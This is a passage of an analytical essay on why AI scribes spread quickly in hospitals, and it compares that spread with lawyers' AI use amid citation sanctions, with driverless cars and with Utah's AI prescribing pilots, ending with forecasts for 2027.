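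The decision depends on the value of the clinician's time and doesn't change across the plausible range for revenue. The scribe pays for itself once an hour of that time is worth about $50. The time saving could also be larger. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, pilot clinicians spent a median of 2.4 fewer minutes in the EHR per appointment than similar clinicians. Over 20 visits that is 48 minutes, enough to justify even a $600 license.

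On these figures, a hospital would lose money on AI scribes if it counted only revenue, yet many hospitals buy them. They may be considering staff turnover, which narrow measures of return leave out, according to a commentary quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*. If replacing a doctor costs $500,000, a hospital losing $205 a month on that doctor's scribe would break even if the scribe cut the doctor's chance of leaving by half a percentage point a year.

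Liability would change the decision only if its cost were about four times the assumed amount, which is possible because the one-in-10,000 figure is a guess. Asking for consent costs about 42 cents a visit, so in California it is worth doing if the chance of owing $5,000 for an unlawful recording is greater than one in 12,000 per visit.

An extra minute of checking per note is enough to cancel the gain. Buyers of AI for other professional work should therefore find out how long a proper check takes before they assess the quality of the drafts.

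### Five features that made entry easy

AI scribes entered hospitals under favorable conditions, each of which lowered a cost in the decision rule or raised the benefit:

- A licensed person signs the output, so nobody had to settle who answers for it before hospitals could buy. Vendors could also leave most of the liability with their customers.
- An existing contract form, the business associate agreement, covers the data.
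- The clinician can correct errors before anyone relies on the note.
- No American regulator has to approve a basic AI scribe in advance.
- The buyer gains directly, even if no other hospital adopts.

Speech recognition had much the same legal advantages and still took decades to become routine. Hospitals saved typists' wages, but doctors spent more time on corrections. The software therefore has to benefit the person who uses it as well as the organization that pays for it. EHRs offered a weaker direct benefit because part of their value depended on sharing records with neighboring providers, and adoption rose quickly only after large federal subsidies.

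Lawyers' filings, driverless cars and Utah's prescribing pilots have different combinations of these features.

| Feature | Lawyers' filings | Driverless cars | AI prescribing in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| A licensed person signs | Yes, unless people represent themselves | No | At first, then only for some cases |
| An existing contract form covers the data | Partly | Not a major obstacle | No, the state wrote terms for each pilot |
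| Someone can correct errors before use | Yes | No | At first, then often only afterwards |
| No advance approval | Yes | No, in California | No |
| The buyer gains directly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Lawyers keep using AI despite the fines

Lawyers' use of AI has grown quickly. 8am, which sells software to law firms, surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025 (LawNext, *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year*, 2026). The share using general-purpose AI at work had risen from 31% to 69% in a year (8am, 2026). Among law firm attorneys, the share using AI at least three times a week rose from 27% to 47% (Law360, *What Attorneys Really Think About AI*, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) names competition as the main reason firms adopt AI.

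These surveys cover tasks from emails to research, and people interested in AI may be more likely to answer them. But AI is evidently reaching court documents too. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a sample of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share of text that detection software flagged as AI-generated rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. Detectors make mistakes, and people without lawyers wrote some of the complaints, so the 18% figure doesn't measure lawyers' use of AI.

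Invented citations have multiplied at the same time. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, tracks legal decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, mostly fake citations. It contained 212 cases in July 2025 (Jones, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*). By October 2026, a public tracker listed 2,203 (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*). Some of that tenfold growth probably reflects better reporting, but 1,264 of the cases date from 2026.

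Courts have imposed heavier penalties for false AI citations because lighter ones didn't deter people, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). A federal judge in New York ended a case over such citations and ordered the attorney responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Another judge barred a California attorney from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay costs of up to $10,000 (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). In Delaware, a judge found that three attorneys had broken conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute, took responsibility for its errors anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

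The decision rule may explain why such penalties haven't stopped lawyers from using AI. A lawyer who saves an hour a week, valued at $300, gains about $15,000 a year. A 1% annual chance of paying $39,000 has an expected cost of only $390 a year. Losing a client's case or a license would cost far more, but a lawyer can avoid most of the risk by looking up each citation. Sanctions give lawyers a much stronger reason to check citations than to stop using AI, just as privacy suits give hospitals a reason to ask for consent.

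A fake citation is also easier to catch than an omission from a clinical note, because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look and can check whether the case exists. Subtler errors are harder to catch. In 933 of the 2,203 court matters, someone cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. When Demir removed the correct answer from a set of questions about what courts had held, six language models still chose a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time, although they could answer "none of these." One model gave half as many wrong citations when its answers were accepted only if a second, cheaper kind of model agreed.

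The signature also works less well when the signer isn't a professional. People representing themselves accounted for 803 of the 1,345 incidents recorded by April 2026, and attorneys for 509, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025, since updated). People without a lawyer can be sanctioned too, but they have no license to lose and often can't afford a legal database.

Law lacks a standard data contract like the one HIPAA requires, and data security was the top concern in the 8am survey, according to the D.C. Bar. That may be one reason only 46% of firms had adopted general-purpose AI when 69% of individuals were using it. British GPs likewise started using AI scribes before their practices had formally bought them. A manager at one large law firm, BCLP, attributed delays to vetting tools, training staff and setting rules rather than to lawyers' reluctance (Bloomberg Law's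 *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows*).

### Driverless cars had no one to sign

A driverless car has no licensed person who can approve each maneuver, and nobody can undo a collision. The operating company can't pass the liability to a driver, so it has to make the car reliable before selling many rides.

That took more than two decades. Developers needed experience on real roads to improve the software, but safety limited how much driving they could add in each round. Prospect also points to the huge number of unusual situations that cars encounter.

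Permits added to the delay in some places. California requires a company to get permission from one agency to operate driverless cars and from another to carry paying passengers. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020. California didn't let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. Arizona required much less paperwork, but Phoenix's wide, dry roads are also easier to drive on, so the three-year gap can't be attributed to permits alone.

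Regulators can also suspend an approval after one accident. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

Waymo's driverless cars were already providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week by spring 2025. A company that runs its own fleet doesn't have to persuade thousands of professionals to change their habits, as Vanderbilt had to when it gave its clinicians an AI scribe. Removing the human seems to delay a product's entry into the market, but it may speed up growth once the product works and regulators allow it.

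### Utah is removing the doctor in stages

Utah's AI prescribing pilots test what happens when professionals gradually stop reviewing prescriptions. A 2024 state law lets officials temporarily waive some rules so companies can try AI. Since January 2026, an AI service called Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for $4 each, from a list of about 190 medicines.

Under the pilot's design, physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription goes to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI then works alone unless its rules require it to call a clinician. The state also describes random checks in this last phase.

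On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That answer is reasonable for the first phase but doesn't address what happens when the review becomes less strict.

Doctronic had to refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes to leave the first phase, and it hadn't done so by late April, Deseret News (2026) reported. Between January and September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests. If only completed renewals count, that is about a quarter of the 2,250 it needed, and the rest would take about two more years at the same pace. A clinician who uses an AI scribe for 20 visits a day produces more than 2,317 notes in nine months.

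Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. State reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns after both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. It is hard to turn this into an error rate without knowing how many renewals they checked. Researchers quoted by Nonalgorithmic note that public materials don't show whether the AI can see lab results or doctors' notes. If it can't, it may be unable to recognize some cases it should refer to a physician.

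Nolla Health's pilot goes further because its AI starts new treatments. The AI can prescribe only preapproved topical treatments to adults with non-severe acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription in advance. In the next stage, with 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

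Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. If clinicians disagreed with 4% in the 500-patient stage, they would find about 20 prescriptions they wouldn't have written, and patients would already have received them. That rate may be acceptable for a mild acne cream, but it would be much more worrying for a blood thinner.

The two companies' terms assign responsibility differently. Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for harm, as Michelle Mello of Stanford noted in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, though the company has AI malpractice insurance. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) prohibits Nolla from using such disclaimers, requires it to submit its terms for review before launch, and bans it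 from selling patients' data. Utah therefore replaced part of what a doctor's signature does with a promise from the company, though patients haven't yet tested that promise in court.

Approval has not been a large obstacle. Utah's waiver can't override federal law, and law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's tool might need FDA review. But the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in AI prescription renewals, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah has since approved more companies, and two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, 2026). Mello warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that accepting one use of AI can quickly give it a much larger role than anyone planned.

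### Do safety-critical sectors adopt AI slowly?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and getting those products adopted across society. A breakthrough can speed up invention without doing much to speed up the other two, because companies still have to build something reliable, organizations have to change how they work, and regulators may have to approve.

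Their evidence includes about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior or outcomes, such as criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most still rely on decades-old statistical techniques. They also cite a hospital tool from Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It had learned in part from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

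AI scribes are a partial counterexample to the idea that regulation and liability slow adoption. They handle sensitive data in a heavily regulated sector, and their errors can injure patients. Yet they spread far faster than speech recognition did. Within about two years, most hospitals on Epic had one or were installing one.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that drafting a note isn't safety-critical, because the doctor still makes the diagnosis, chooses the drug and signs the record. They could also distinguish installing software from using it, as they do for generative AI in general. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Clinicians' use of AI scribes has also lagged behind access, and the time savings have been modest, as Narayanan and Kapoor's theory would predict.

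This reply is mostly right, but it narrows the theory. If a task stops being safety-critical once a professional checks it, the prediction applies only to software acting alone, not to medicine or law as a whole. Both fields could then quickly adopt a great deal of AI for drafting. The professional also has to actually read the draft, because a doctor who signs without reading has in effect let the software write the record.

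The theory would also be impossible to disprove if people decided which tasks were safety-critical only after seeing how fast AI spread. A fairer test would classify tasks beforehand, by how badly an uncorrected error could hurt someone and whether a person reliably checks the output. By that standard, AI prescribing without prior review is safety-critical, and its slow start in Utah supports Narayanan and Kapoor, as does the long development of driverless cars. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay that rejects their wider conclusions, accepts that adoption in safety-critical fields is slow.

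### Three forecasts for the end of 2027

These forecasts follow from the features above, and each could turn out to be wrong by December 31, 2027.

| Forecast | Measure | What would refute it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers will use AI more despite sanctions | Share of law firm attorneys using AI at least three times a week in Law360's 2027 survey | A figure below 55% | 85% |
| Sanctions won't end false citations | Total cases in Charlotin's database | Fewer than 3,500 cases | 80% |
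| AI prescribing without prior review will stay rare | Number of US states where patients can get a prescription that no clinician approved beforehand | Six or more states | 85% |

Lawyers' use of AI rose by 20 percentage points in the previous year and has to rise by only eight more for the forecast to be correct. A fall in use would suggest that liability after the fact deters professionals more than the record of AI scribes implies.

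*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) listed 1,545 cases of false citations on June 4, 2026, and 2,203 in October. The count grew by roughly 150 cases a month, above the about 90 a month required for the forecast to come true. Automatic citation checkers could slow the growth a lot. So could verification rules like those that Texas and the State Bar of California have proposed, although rules alone won't help people who don't know about them. If the database closes or changes what it counts, the forecast is void.

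Prescribing is harder to predict because a few decisions by officials could determine the outcome. Doctronic has discussed expanding to Arizona and Wyoming, and other states may copy Utah. A federal law allowing AI to prescribe could prove the forecast wrong within months. Without one, each state has to waive or rewrite its own rules, and patients have to go through the stage in which a physician approves every prescription.

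### The danger of generalizing from one success

AI scribes had all five favorable features, so their success can't show which ones mattered. Perhaps only the relief from typing did, and hospitals would have accepted an approval process to get it. Lawyers' use of AI can't show which ones mattered either, because it shares most of the same features.

It is also early to draw predictions from this case, because any malpractice verdicts over AI scribes may still be years away. Before October 2023, Cruise also seemed to show that driverless car companies could work well with regulators. A single badly injured patient and a large award against a hospital could change buyers' views of AI scribes, although the Alabama insulin verdict seems to have had little effect on purchases.

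Researchers could learn more by looking for failures, meaning AI products that few people adopted even though they had a professional to sign the output, an existing data contract, correctable errors, no approval requirement and a clear gain for the buyer. If such failures are common, these five features are a poor guide to what will spread next.
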